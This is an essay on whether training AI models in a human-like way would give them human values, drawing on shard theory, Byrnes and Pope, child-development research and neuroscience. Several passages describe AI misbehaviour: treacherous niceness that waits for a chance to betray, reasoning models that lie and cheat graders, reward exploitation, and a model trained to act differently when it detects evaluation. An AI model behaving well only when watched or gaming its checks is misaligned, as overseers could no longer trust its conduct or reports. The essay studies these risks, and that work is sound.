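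Early feedback also worked better than late feedback. The table gives the scores for personal information, again with lower being better.

| When the model received feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 0.0013 |
| In the second half of training only | 0.0018 |
| In the last tenth only | 0.0023 |

Models given early feedback also resisted attacks better. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out personal information, it took ten rounds to get as much from them as it got in one round from a model given late feedback. But every method left models vulnerable, and the attacks were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

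The experiment makes the timing of feedback more brain-like, but not the way feedback works. In conditional training, the model is never rewarded for its own actions, although Pope described the experiment as essentially reinforcement learning throughout pretraining. The model learns to predict both good and bad text, labelled as such, so the "bad" marker would still make it produce bad text. Two of the other methods came from reinforcement learning and gave more weight to sentences with high scores. They barely improved the output and made the models less capable.

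Pope saw a closer parallel in the rats that suddenly wanted salt. A developer can switch on the "good" marker much as a lack of salt switches on the rat's learned pointer, and Pope imagined further markers for politeness or factual accuracy. The two cases are alike in how the behavior is switched on, but someone outside the model has to decide when to use the marker, whereas the rat's own body triggers its pointer.

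### What a model reads becomes what it does

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that pretraining has no counterpart in the brain. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in the text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. A child who watches her father cook learns to predict what he will do next, but there is no simple way to translate her predictions of sights and sounds into the commands she must send to her own muscles to cook.

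People often imitate each other, and Byrnes says they do it because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up and less likely if someone you despise does, although you learn just as much about skateboarding either way. A freshly pretrained language model has no such preference and continues the text of a hero or a villain in whatever way is most probable.

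The two-choice learner from the section on reinforcement shows how much this matters. Suppose that people in a large body of text help in 70% of cases and walk away in the other 30%. A learner that predicts the text with a probability p of helping has an average loss of

L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where its slope, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero. If the learner then acts with the same probabilities, it helps in 70% of cases.

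Suppose a learner receives a reward of 1 for helping and 0.9 for walking away. If it helps with probability p, its average reward is p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.1p, which is highest when it always helps.

| Probability of helping | Average prediction loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.950 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.970 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.990 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.999 |

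Under the earlier update rule, each act changes the learner's weight for the situation by 0.1ηp(1 − p) on average. This is always positive, so with small enough steps the learner drifts towards always helping. If the two rewards were swapped, it would drift just as steadily towards never helping, whatever people in the text did. Even a small difference in reward therefore pushes the learner towards one extreme, whereas prediction preserves the mixture of conduct in the data.

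Language models receive both kinds of training, and developers often limit how far the second can move a model from the first. The usual tool is a penalty for departing from the pretrained probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best odds of helping become

p / (1 − p) = (0.7 / 0.3) × e^(0.1/β).

The learner stops at a probability of 0.86 with β = 0.1 and at 0.997 with β = 0.02, where hardly any of the original mixture remains. Byrnes describes reinforcement from human ratings as "a gentle thumb on the scale", which fits the larger β. He thinks that reward in a brain, by contrast, builds the whole pattern of behaviour.

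He estimates that about 99% of what makes a current language model competent comes from pretraining. He illustrates this with a difficult mathematical proof, using numbers he says are partly made up. A random network would have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of writing the proof, a pretrained one 0.1%, one also trained on ratings 1%, and one trained further on checkable problems 30%. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95%. But anyone who needs the proof would mainly notice the rise from 0.1% to 30%, which comes entirely from the later training. Both ways of counting are reasonable, so the 99% shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

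Byrnes also accepts that language models don't always act as people would. Much of their training text is fiction or raw data, and users can trick them into doing things no sensible person would do. His claim is about where their conduct comes from, and it seems right. It also creates a problem for Pope's painting analogy, because pretraining is closer to the photograph than to the second painting. It copies the visible record of human values without the process that produced those values. But the record is enormous, and it includes much about what people want that no designer would have thought to write down.

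### Values that people learn through language

One reply is that people also get many of their values from other people's words. Nobody has an innate view about tax evasion or freedom of the press. Societies work out such views over centuries, partly because large groups can't function without shared rules, and children take them in through stories, arguments and corrections. On this account, a child starts with innate drives that supply pleasure, pain and affection, and language connects those feelings to much more abstract ideas. A language model that has learned the same associations would have most of what makes up human values, but without the innate starting point.

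People write down their ideals more often than they live up to them, so a model that learned from text might reflect those ideals better than one that learned by copying human behaviour.

It doesn't fully answer Byrnes, though. Children hear about both kindness and meanness from an early age, so no child is kind simply because she doesn't know she could be mean. Something has to make her act on kindness rather than meanness. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man in a queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and will join it only if he wants some. Most people seeing the same thing also feel some pull to do what others are doing, so that pull comes from the observer.

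### When children copy, and whom

In 1965, Albert Bandura tested the difference between learning an action and performing it. He showed nursery-school children a film in which an adult attacked an inflatable doll. In one version the adult then received sweets and praise, in another the adult was scolded, and in the third nothing happened. Children who had seen the scolding copied the attack less when they were left with the doll. But when Bandura offered all the children juice and stickers for showing what the adult had done, the differences between the groups disappeared. All three groups had learned the actions, and the consequences the children expected determined whether they performed them.

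Younger children also seem to choose what to copy. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) let 14-month-old infants watch an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own heads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself, apparently because the infants could see why she hadn't used her hands. Paulus and colleagues (2011) offered a simpler explanation, that infants copy the forehead action more when they can match the adult's posture with their own bodies. If so, the infants were selective without reasoning about the adult's purpose.

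Imitation also depends on who is acting. Buttelmann and colleagues (2013) found that 14-month-olds imitated someone who had spoken their own language more than someone who had spoken a foreign one. This is what we would expect from Byrnes's skateboarding example, and it appears at an age when few children know many words.

Other findings fit his account less well. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, so the useless steps were easy to spot, the chimpanzees left them out but the children still copied them. A child who imitates only to get the reward has no reason to copy the useless steps.

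Children quickly treat what they copy as the right way to act. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a game with an invented name, and then a puppet played it differently. The three-year-olds in particular objected, and some told the puppet it was playing wrong. In a study by Schmidt and colleagues (2016), three-year-olds protested even though they had seen an adult do something only once, with no sign that she was teaching a rule.

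Byrnes can say that these children copy because they want to fit in with the people around them. That may be true, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he could explain any imitation by a wish to imitate. A separate drive to copy, or plain habit, would produce much of the same behaviour. The clearest evidence for him is that children, unlike a model that has only been pretrained, copy some people and not others, and hold back actions they have learned well.

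This limits what engineers can expect from imitation. Children seem to develop a wish to follow norms very early and to need only a few examples, so a learner with the same wish could acquire a culture from little data. A learner without it might need billions of examples, and language models do read far more words than any child hears.

### How developers shape current models

Post-training has changed since Pope spoke. The earliest assistants needed almost no post-training. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic could get a usable assistant from a pretrained model by showing it fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and letting it continue a new one. Developers now adjust the model itself. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Anthropic runs the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforces responses that are helpful, accurate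 and thoughtful, and makes inaccurate or harmful ones less likely.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists several sources of these signals: human feedback, training in selected character traits, and "constitutional AI", in which a model judges responses against written principles. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution for Claude that gives reasons for its principles. Anthropic says Claude uses this document to produce training data.

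The use of rewards has grown fastest for tasks where a program can check the answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or by running the model's code. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card (August 2025) that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave more detail in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. It rewarded one pretrained model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. The model's success rate on a mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

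DeepSeek avoided using a learned judge for this stage because models find ways to exploit one during long training. A program that checks the answer to an equation is much harder to exploit. On AXRP, Pope described a language model whose developers had pushed it too hard towards positive sentiment. It steered every conversation to a wedding party, and when it couldn't, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding.

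### More reward, from a different source

The growing use of reinforcement learning makes a model's learning history more human in one respect, because the model learns from the results of its own actions. During pretraining, it learns only from existing text. During reinforcement learning on a checkable task, it tries something, gets feedback on whether it worked, and changes accordingly, as a child does with a jigsaw puzzle.

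The source of the reward is much less human. Children get a large part of their rewards from other people, and their innate social drives stay active even while they practise arithmetic. When a model is trained by solving millions of problems, other people's relief, gratitude or hurt feelings don't affect its reward unless its developers add such signals. Without them, the model is rewarded only for its score, and it would earn full marks for any method of cheating that the grader missed.

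Byrnes worries about this stage most. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three parts:

- nice behaviour that stays nice when circumstances change;
- nice behaviour that would turn to betrayal if a good opportunity arose;
- everything else, such as rudeness and incoherence.

Suppose the shares are 45% lasting niceness, 5% treacherous niceness, and 50% rudeness and incoherence. Ratings remove most of the rude and incoherent part. If they removed all of it, the shares would become 90% lasting and 10% treacherous niceness. The ratio between them would still be nine to one, because the two look identical to raters. The ratio is favourable because nice people in the training text are usually not plotting anything. Byrnes expects training on checkable tasks to make it worse, since that training rewards success by any means that work.

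As evidence, Byrnes cites experienced users who found that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI admitted to using training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Developers can fix such tasks, so the users' reports are weaker evidence of a general law. Byrnes grants that better tasks would help, but says he doesn't know whether the damage could be eliminated.

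The amount of reinforcement is therefore a poor guide to whether a training history is human-like. Pope hoped to see more reward, spread over the whole of training, because the brain works that way. But a developer could do this by rewarding only programming, and end up with training that is less like a childhood than before.

### Choosing a character

If most of a model's behaviour comes from pretraining, post-training has to build on what the model has already learned. A model needs some idea of who wrote a text to continue it well. *llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a half-finished moisturiser review. To continue it as well as possible, the model has to guess that the author is probably a woman with dry skin who reads a lot about skincare. A model that can continue any text has therefore learned to produce a huge number of characters.

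Marks and colleagues build on this, proposing that post-training selects one character, the Assistant, from those the model has learned and then refines it. In their account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, and how the model generalizes depends on what sort of character would give that response to that request.

Bayes' rule shows both the strength and the limit of such evidence. Suppose pretraining has produced two candidates for the Assistant. The carer helps 95% of the time whether or not anyone is watching. The opportunist helps 95% of the time when someone is watching and 10% of the time otherwise. At the start, the carer has a probability of 0.90 and the opportunist 0.10. A thousand examples of help in front of a watcher leave those figures exactly as they were, because both characters predict them equally well. One example of help with nobody watching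 raises the carer to

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.99.

This is the same puzzle as Alexander's about "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", and it explains why Byrnes's ratings don't change the ratio. Developers can write examples in which the Assistant believes it is alone, but the model may still detect signs that someone is checking.

As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite responses from Claude models that resemble common human writing but that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", the standard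 goal of a dangerous AI in stories about AI takeover.

Researchers have also found evidence inside the models. Some internal patterns are active when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people, and strengthening them makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too. Character selection would also explain why training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can lead it to other kinds, since a person who does one is more likely to do others.

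Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is, and whether anything other than the Assistant could direct the model's behaviour. Long training with rewards could also build habits that don't belong to any character in the text. Marks and colleagues still call AI assistants "shockingly human-like", though they describe the training of language models as quite unlike human learning.

If that combination is accurate, it is a problem for both sides of the larger dispute, because a network can acquire human-like conduct by learning from what people have written, without a human-like training process or a brain's architecture. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, the innate drive to be liked and admired, because they imitate people who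 have it. Optimists take this as a sign that the behaviour can be made reliable, while pessimists answer that it is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful.

### Changing the text

If a model's behavior comes from characters in its training text, changing the text should change the behavior. Berglund and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea in 2023. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

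In 2025 Hua and colleagues used the same method to create a model that behaves differently during tests. They trained Llama Nemotron, a language model, on documents saying that it adds type hints (a kind of label in Python code) only during evaluations. The model then added type hints both when it was told it was being evaluated and when it could infer this itself.

Both experiments added documents to a model that had already finished pretraining. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues instead trained models with 6.9 billion connection strengths from scratch on text containing different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences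 but did not remove them.

The result supports the suggestion by Marks and colleagues that developers should add good examples of AI characters to the training text. It also fits what Korbak and colleagues found about early feedback. But the models were fairly small and made their choices in written scenarios. A description of good conduct may also have less effect on a model that later gets large rewards for something else.

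Descriptions can influence children in a similar way, though much less strongly. Bryan, Master and Walton (2014) found that children between three and six helped more after an adult talked to them about "being a helper" than after an adult talked about "helping". In a later experiment by Foster-Hanson and colleagues, children who had heard about "being a helper" were less willing to help again after trying and failing than children who had heard only about "helping".

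## Whether architecture changes how learned values generalize

Changing the text a network learns from can change how it acts. The fourth premise of the case for shard theory, that architecture matters little, is about what happens when the experience stays the same but the learner's architecture changes.

Children encounter only some of the situations in which a person might need help. Architecture could matter because the rule a learner applies to new situations depends partly on how it represents them.

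### Two learners with the same reward

The two-choice learner from the section on reinforcement uses the feature "child in need" to represent both a child it watches fall over and a child out of sight. A second learner represents the unseen child with the feature "figure in a report", which is absent whenever it looks at a child. Both learners start with all weights at 0, help one child in view, and receive a reward of 1.

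| Probability of helping | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Child in view, before the reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Child in view, after the reward | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Child out of sight, after the reward | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Reward changes only the weights of features that are present, so the second learner's concern for the child in the report would stay at 0.50 even after a thousand rewards for helping children in view. Testing both learners only on children in view would show no difference between them.

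If x is the situation in which the learner received its reward and x′ is a new one, the sum of weights in the new situation changes by

η r (1 − p)(x·x′),

where x·x′ is the number of features that the two situations share. The first learner's two situations share one feature and the second learner's share none.

Real architectures build in assumptions of this kind. A convolutional network uses the same small detectors everywhere in a picture, so what it learns about a dog in one corner also applies to a dog in another. A network with separate connections for each position has to learn to recognize dogs in each corner.

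But most networks also learn their own features, which the two-choice learner can't do. If the second learner had read enough about children to represent the report with "child in need", its probability would have risen to 0.62 as well. Pope's case for the fourth premise depends on experience correcting a learner's features in this way.

### Noise and flat solutions

On the AXRP podcast, Pope argued that brains and artificial networks share many of their inductive biases, partly because both learn with a lot of noise. Artificial networks usually compute each training step from a small random batch of examples, so their connection strengths change somewhat randomly.

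Suppose two settings of a network's connections both fit the data perfectly, but the error rises much more steeply around one of them. If jitter moves a connection by a typical distance s, the average error is ½cs², where c measures the steepness. With s = 0.1, the error is 0.5 when c is 100 and 0.005 when c is 1. A noisy learner will tend to leave the steep setting and stay at the flat one. Pope thinks the brain's connections jitter too, so it would also tend toward solutions that tolerate small changes. He admitted that he had always heard the brain was noisy but didn't know what observations supported this.

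Even if he is right about the noise, two learners that both favour flat solutions can settle on different behaviours because their architectures differ. One network multiplies its input by an adjustable number w. Another has an adjustable number v and a fixed tenfold amplifier, so it multiplies its input by 10v. Both can pass a signal through unchanged, with w = 1 or v = 0.1. But a random error of 0.1 in w changes the first network's multiplier by 0.1, while the same error in v changes the second's by 1, so the same behaviour is a much flatter solution in the first network than in the second.

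### How a network's tendencies come to match its data

Pope puts more weight on a second argument, that training changes how a network generalizes. One way to measure this is the neural tangent kernel, which gives the effect that a small training step on one example would have on the network's output for another. For the two-choice learner, the kernel is x·x′, the number of shared features, and it never changes, whereas in a deep network it changes throughout training.

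Pope illustrated this with an experiment much like one that Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) describe in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*. They trained a six-layer network, with 256 units in each layer, to tell whether a point in a square lay inside a central disc that covered half the square. After some training, the outline of the disc appeared among the patterns in which the network's outputs changed most easily. The changes also became concentrated in fewer patterns. Before training, the twentieth strongest pattern had 1.5% of the strength of the strongest one, and after 2,000 steps it had 0.2%.

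According to Pope, correcting such a network's mistake about a point near the edge tends to move the whole boundary in or out instead of denting it at that point, because the network has learned that its task involves circles. Baratin and colleagues found a similar match between the kernel and the correct answers when they trained several common architectures on handwritten digits and small photographs.

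By analogy, a learner with long experience of people might treat a correction about one child as a correction about children in general, whatever its architecture. This is plausible, but value generalization is mostly about cases far from the training data, which the experiment doesn't test. Every training point lay inside the square, so two architectures could both learn the disc and still disagree about a point far outside the square.

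### When a simple rule wins

Pope's third argument draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in systems such as neural networks. Many different settings of a network's connections can produce the same behaviour. If one behaviour has many more such settings than another, a learner is more likely to end up with it. In this theory, such a behaviour counts as simple.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how simplicity competes with accuracy. Let d be the extra average error of a simple rule compared with a complex one, and let k be the extra complexity of the complex rule. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple rule is roughly

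k ln n − dn.

The first term grows slowly and the second grows steadily, so the simple rule can win at first and lose later.

Alexander's example of theft fits this pattern. "Never steal" is simple, but it predicts punishment for thefts that nobody notices. "Don't get caught stealing" is more complex and fits the actual punishments slightly better. With made-up values of k = 2 and d = 0.01, the odds change as follows.

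| Number of lessons | Odds of "never steal" against "don't get caught" |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3,700 to 1 |
| 1,000 | About 45 to 1 |
| 2,000 | About 1 to 120 |

A child whose lessons stop before about the 1,460th keeps the honest rule, while a machine that has many more of the same lessons after that point loses it. So the amount of experience alone could change the resulting value.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are more worried about the reverse case, in which people want the network to learn the complex rule. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a network might learn a cruder rule that works for most of its training examples. They acknowledge that most results in the theory describe an idealised learner that weighs all possible settings at once, which ordinary training doesn't do. But they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues that is broadly consistent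 with the theory. In it, small networks similar to language models first approached a simple general solution, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks.

This theory gives good reasons to think that data matter a lot, but it doesn't justify Pope's inference that architecture can't determine a network's inductive biases very strongly. The complexity of a rule depends on how many settings of a particular network produce it, so a different architecture could make the same rule much easier or harder to express. In the formula, changing the architecture can change k.

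Filan also pointed out that if data determine how a learner generalizes, people and networks should turn out quite different, because they learn from very different data. Pope partly agreed, but said that different kinds of data lead to strangely similar results. His main evidence came from people, but he also cited networks. Those trained only on images and those trained only on text arrange their concepts in similar ways, and GPT-3 could learn to classify pictures from a few examples when someone converted the pictures into text.

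### Blind people and people with one hemisphere

Pope pointed out that blind people have much the same morality as sighted people. He said the same is true of people who have had only one hemisphere of the brain since soon after birth. The brain probably never evolved to handle either condition, since few such people would have survived in the distant past. He concluded that human values are robust to large changes in what a brain learns from and how it is built.

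Blindness mainly changes a person's learning history, because the eyes don't supply pictures. The evidence broadly supports Pope here. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned adults who had been blind from birth while they listened to stories about what people believed, and found that the same brain regions were active as in sighted listeners. Children born blind often take longer to understand that other people can hold false beliefs, but they do learn it.

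This finding weakens Turner's argument about blindness in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. For at least one part of thinking about people, an innate circuit could read from much the same brain area in blind and sighted people.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain, usually in childhood, to stop severe epilepsy. This changes the brain's architecture. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had the surgery as children and found that the remaining hemisphere contained the usual large networks, with stronger links between them. People who have had the surgery typically have weakness on one side of the body and have lost half of their field of vision. Many also have intellectual disabilities, often because of the disease that made surgery necessary. Pope's claim that they behave almost identically to everyone else is therefore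 overstated. Brain scans and ability tests are also only indirect evidence of what someone values.

Smaller brain injuries can impair moral behavior more than larger ones. Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults whose prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was damaged before they were 16 months old. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally. But they lied and stole, showed little remorse, and reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas. People who suffer similar damage as adults usually still know the right answers, even if they don't act on them. So the effect of an unusual architecture seems to depend on which part is missing, and a good upbringing doesn't always make up for the damage.

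The connections between parts of the brain may also affect how people apply learned values. Miller and colleagues (2010) tested six people whose surgeons had cut all or part of the corpus callosum, the fibres that join the hemispheres. Most people blame someone who tries to poison a friend and fails more than someone who poisons a friend by accident. These patients judged mainly by the outcome and largely ignored what the person had believed. The sample is very small and all six had a history of epilepsy, but cutting the connection apparently changed how they applied moral ideas they had learned long before.

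Everyone in these studies had a human upbringing and, after their operation or injury, still had the brainstem and hypothalamus, where Byrnes thinks most innate drives originate. The cases can therefore show how much the cortex can vary without disrupting human values when those drives are present, but not what would happen in a network without them. The two people with early prefrontal damage are also compatible with Martin's view that architecture acts mainly through what the brain finds rewarding, because the injury may have stopped them from learning normally from punishment or other people's disapproval.

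### Comparing networks one difference at a time

With artificial networks, unlike with wolves and dogs, researchers can change the architecture and leave the rest alone.

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) investigated what makes an image network agree with people about which things are alike. They used an existing collection of 1.46 million judgments from 5,301 people, who had looked at three pictures at a time, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and chosen the odd one out. For each network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar internal representations and counted the third as the network's choice.

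Among networks with the same architecture, agreement with people varied substantially with the training objective, but changing the architecture while keeping the same objective made little difference. This was true even though some of the architectures were much better at naming what was in a photograph, and the correlation between that accuracy and agreement with people was only 0.099. Larger networks agreed with people no more often than small ones. Training data made a clear difference, and the networks that agreed with people most had learned from captioned pictures or from very large and varied collections.

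The researchers also used some of the human choices to fit a simple adjustment to each network's representations, then tested it on pictures they had held back.

| Method of predicting people's choices | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Best networks, after the adjustment | 60–61.5% |
| Model built directly from human choices | About 64% |
| Best possible score, given how often people disagree | 67.2% |

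The networks trained on captioned images scored similarly even though their datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data of the same kind would close the gap. The networks did well on food and animals and worse on sporting goods and objects associated with royalty.

Brain recordings support the same conclusion. *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, a 2021 study from Colin Conwell's group, compared 72 networks with activity in 16 regions of the human visual system. Even large differences in architecture had very little effect on how well a network predicted the recordings, but its training task had a clear effect. An earlier study, *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), found that architecture was important, but that a network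 also needed training on real-world categories before its layers matched the brain's stages of processing.

Training can also change how the same network extends a category. A cow-shaped mug is an object, but part of the human visual cortex responds to it much as it does to an animal. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, a network retrained to group such lookalikes with animals matched activity in that area better (a correlation of 0.18) than one retrained to group them with objects (0.11) or one given only standard training (0.08). All three correlations are low, so the networks leave most of the pattern in the brain unexplained.

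### Where architecture matters more

A later study, *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023), used tasks in which people learned from pictures and generalized to new ones. Of 86 sets of network representations, 85 predicted people's choices better than chance. The kind of training mattered, as Muttenthaler and colleagues had found, but so did the size of the network.

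In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained a family of image networks, separately varying their size, the amount of training and the kind of images. All three affected how closely the networks resembled recordings from human brains. According to the preprint, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), the networks first came to resemble early sensory areas and needed considerably more data to resemble the prefrontal cortex, the region where early damage had such severe effects in the two patients.

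A 2026 project at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, found that some architectures resemble the brain much more than others when trained with little data and computing power, and that these differences shrink as both increase. This supports Pope's view for the largest networks. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to train a network on roughly one childhood's worth of experience, because architecture seems to matter most when data are scarce.

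Chen and Bonner (2025) offer an explanation for why so many networks resemble the brain in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions along which networks with different architectures, tasks and training data represent pictures. Some dimensions appeared in nearly all the networks, and these most resembled human brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them hardly lowered its resemblance to the brain.

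If Chen and Bonner are right, the common core is insensitive to architecture and to much of the training process, so a network's resemblance to the brain would reveal little about whether it had learned as people do. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues support the same caution in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, where they show that language models can predict how the visual areas of monkeys respond to pictures, even though monkeys have never learned a human language.

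Researchers still disagree about what the comparisons show. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) notes that training data and training objective have often mattered more than architecture, but says the causes of the shared representations are an open question. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) treats the correlations as hints about which constraints are biologically relevant.

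All of this work measures perception. A network can match people's judgment that a cow is more like a sheep than like a candelabra and still differ from them in how it judges the morality of eating cows. The results do make it less likely that an unusual architecture would prevent a network from learning the concepts that human values depend on.

### Preferences that depend on the learner

Experiments on language models come somewhat closer to testing values. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one example, they told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists sometimes came to favour cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes such models answering a question about their favourite animal with remarks like "Purrfect!"

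In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found the same effect with ordinary sentences. A model with a favourite animal paraphrased unrelated text, and training a second model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference generally passed from one model to the other only when both came from the same starting network or closely matched ones. An unrelated model could train on the same numbers without acquiring the preference, so two learners can end up with different preferences after training on identical data.

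This isn't a clean test of architecture, because unrelated models also differ in their starting weights. The training method may matter as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The training data are also unusual, because a reader would find nothing about cats in them. The effect of training on lessons stated in plain words probably depends less on which model is trained.

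To test the fourth premise directly, researchers could train several architectures from scratch on the same text, give them the same rewards, and compare their judgments about moral cases that appeared in neither the text nor the reward training. None of the experiments above did that.

### A different learning rule

Critics of the fourth premise also point out that brains learn and remember differently from current networks. Each difference matters to this dispute only if it would change the resulting values.

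Most artificial neural networks learn by backpropagation, which traces an error backwards and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) proposed that the brain uses a different method, called prospective configuration. The neurons first settle into activity that would have fitted the situation better, and the connections then change to make that activity more likely next time.

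Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear, so it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Suppose that the sight of the river activates one unit in the middle, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and that all three connections have a strength of 1.

With backpropagation and a step size of 0.2, the error in the sound weakens both the connection to the sound and the shared connection from the sight of the river to 0.8. With prospective configuration, the middle unit first settles at 0.67, a compromise between the silence, the smell and the view. After an update with a step size of 0.5, the shared connection is 0.83, the connection to the sound is 0.78 and the connection to the smell is 1.11. The step sizes differ so that both methods teach the bear roughly the same amount about the sound.

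| What the bear expects at its next visit | Sound of water | Smell of salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the injury | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After learning by backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After learning by prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Backpropagation makes the bear expect salmon less, although the salmon was there. Similarly, when a normally punctual and kind grandmother arrives late, a child's attitude toward her could depend on the learning rule. Under one rule the child mainly expects her to be late again, and under the other the child also expects her to be less kind.

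Later visits to the river would repair much of this damage, since each one teaches the bear about the smell again. The learning rule should therefore matter most for lessons that come rarely, as many moral lessons do. Song and colleagues showed that their rule can reproduce patterns from several experiments on people and animals, but nobody has established that the brain as a whole learns this way.

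### Lifelong learning, memory and the body

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release. This keeps its kindness from fading, but the model, unlike a person, can't learn from having hurt someone, except within a single conversation. When developers do train a network further, new material tends to overwrite old skills. The brain seems to reduce this problem partly by replaying earlier experiences during sleep. If values need such maintenance, a network that learned continuously without it could drift away from its values even if its original training had instilled them successfully.

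A child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the early teens, whereas a large language model reads trillions. As the example of theft showed, a learner with more lessons can abandon a rule that a learner with fewer would keep. An engineer could avoid this difference by training the model on less data, but the EPFL project found that architecture matters most with that little data.

People can also remember a single event for decades and return to it when they make a decision. A network's training usually leaves no separate record of each example. The brain needs the hippocampus to form such memories, and studies of moral judgment in people with hippocampal damage have had mixed results. McCormick and colleagues (2016) found that these patients were less willing than others to harm one person to save several. Craver and colleagues (2016) found that people with severe amnesia gave largely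 ordinary answers to moral dilemmas. In both studies, most of the patients had acquired their values before they lost their memory, so the results don't show whether someone could develop human values without this kind of memory.

Having a body may be the most important of these differences. The commenter who called Turner's essay confused traced the emotional force of concepts to bodily signals, such as a racing heart, which a language model knows only from text. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) studied people who had suffered damage in adulthood to a lower part of the prefrontal cortex that helps produce emotional responses. These patients were unusually willing to approve of killing one person to save others, even in ways most people find horrifying. They had grown up with normal brains, so the same kind of upbringing led to different judgments once the emotional response was weaker.

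This would be a reason to give a network some counterpart to bodily signals, but not to build it out of neurons. A designer could feed it a simulated heart rate that rises when someone nearby is in danger, and train it to predict the changes. Whether that signal would have the same effect as a real one depends on what else in the system responds to it. In humans, that includes the innate circuits, which nobody can yet specify.

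## How learned habits become principles for new cases

Even people with ordinary emotional responses face moral questions their upbringing never covered. Someone who learned kindness by helping relatives and neighbours may have to choose between paying for a brother's car repair and giving the same money to flood victims abroad. To generalize its values as a person does, a network with a human-like learning history has to handle such choices similarly.

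Habits alone aren't enough to decide new cases. The two-choice learner from the section on reinforcement has one probability of helping a child in view and another of helping a child out of sight. The learner can't work out from these probabilities which child it should help if it can't help both, or whether it should treat them differently.

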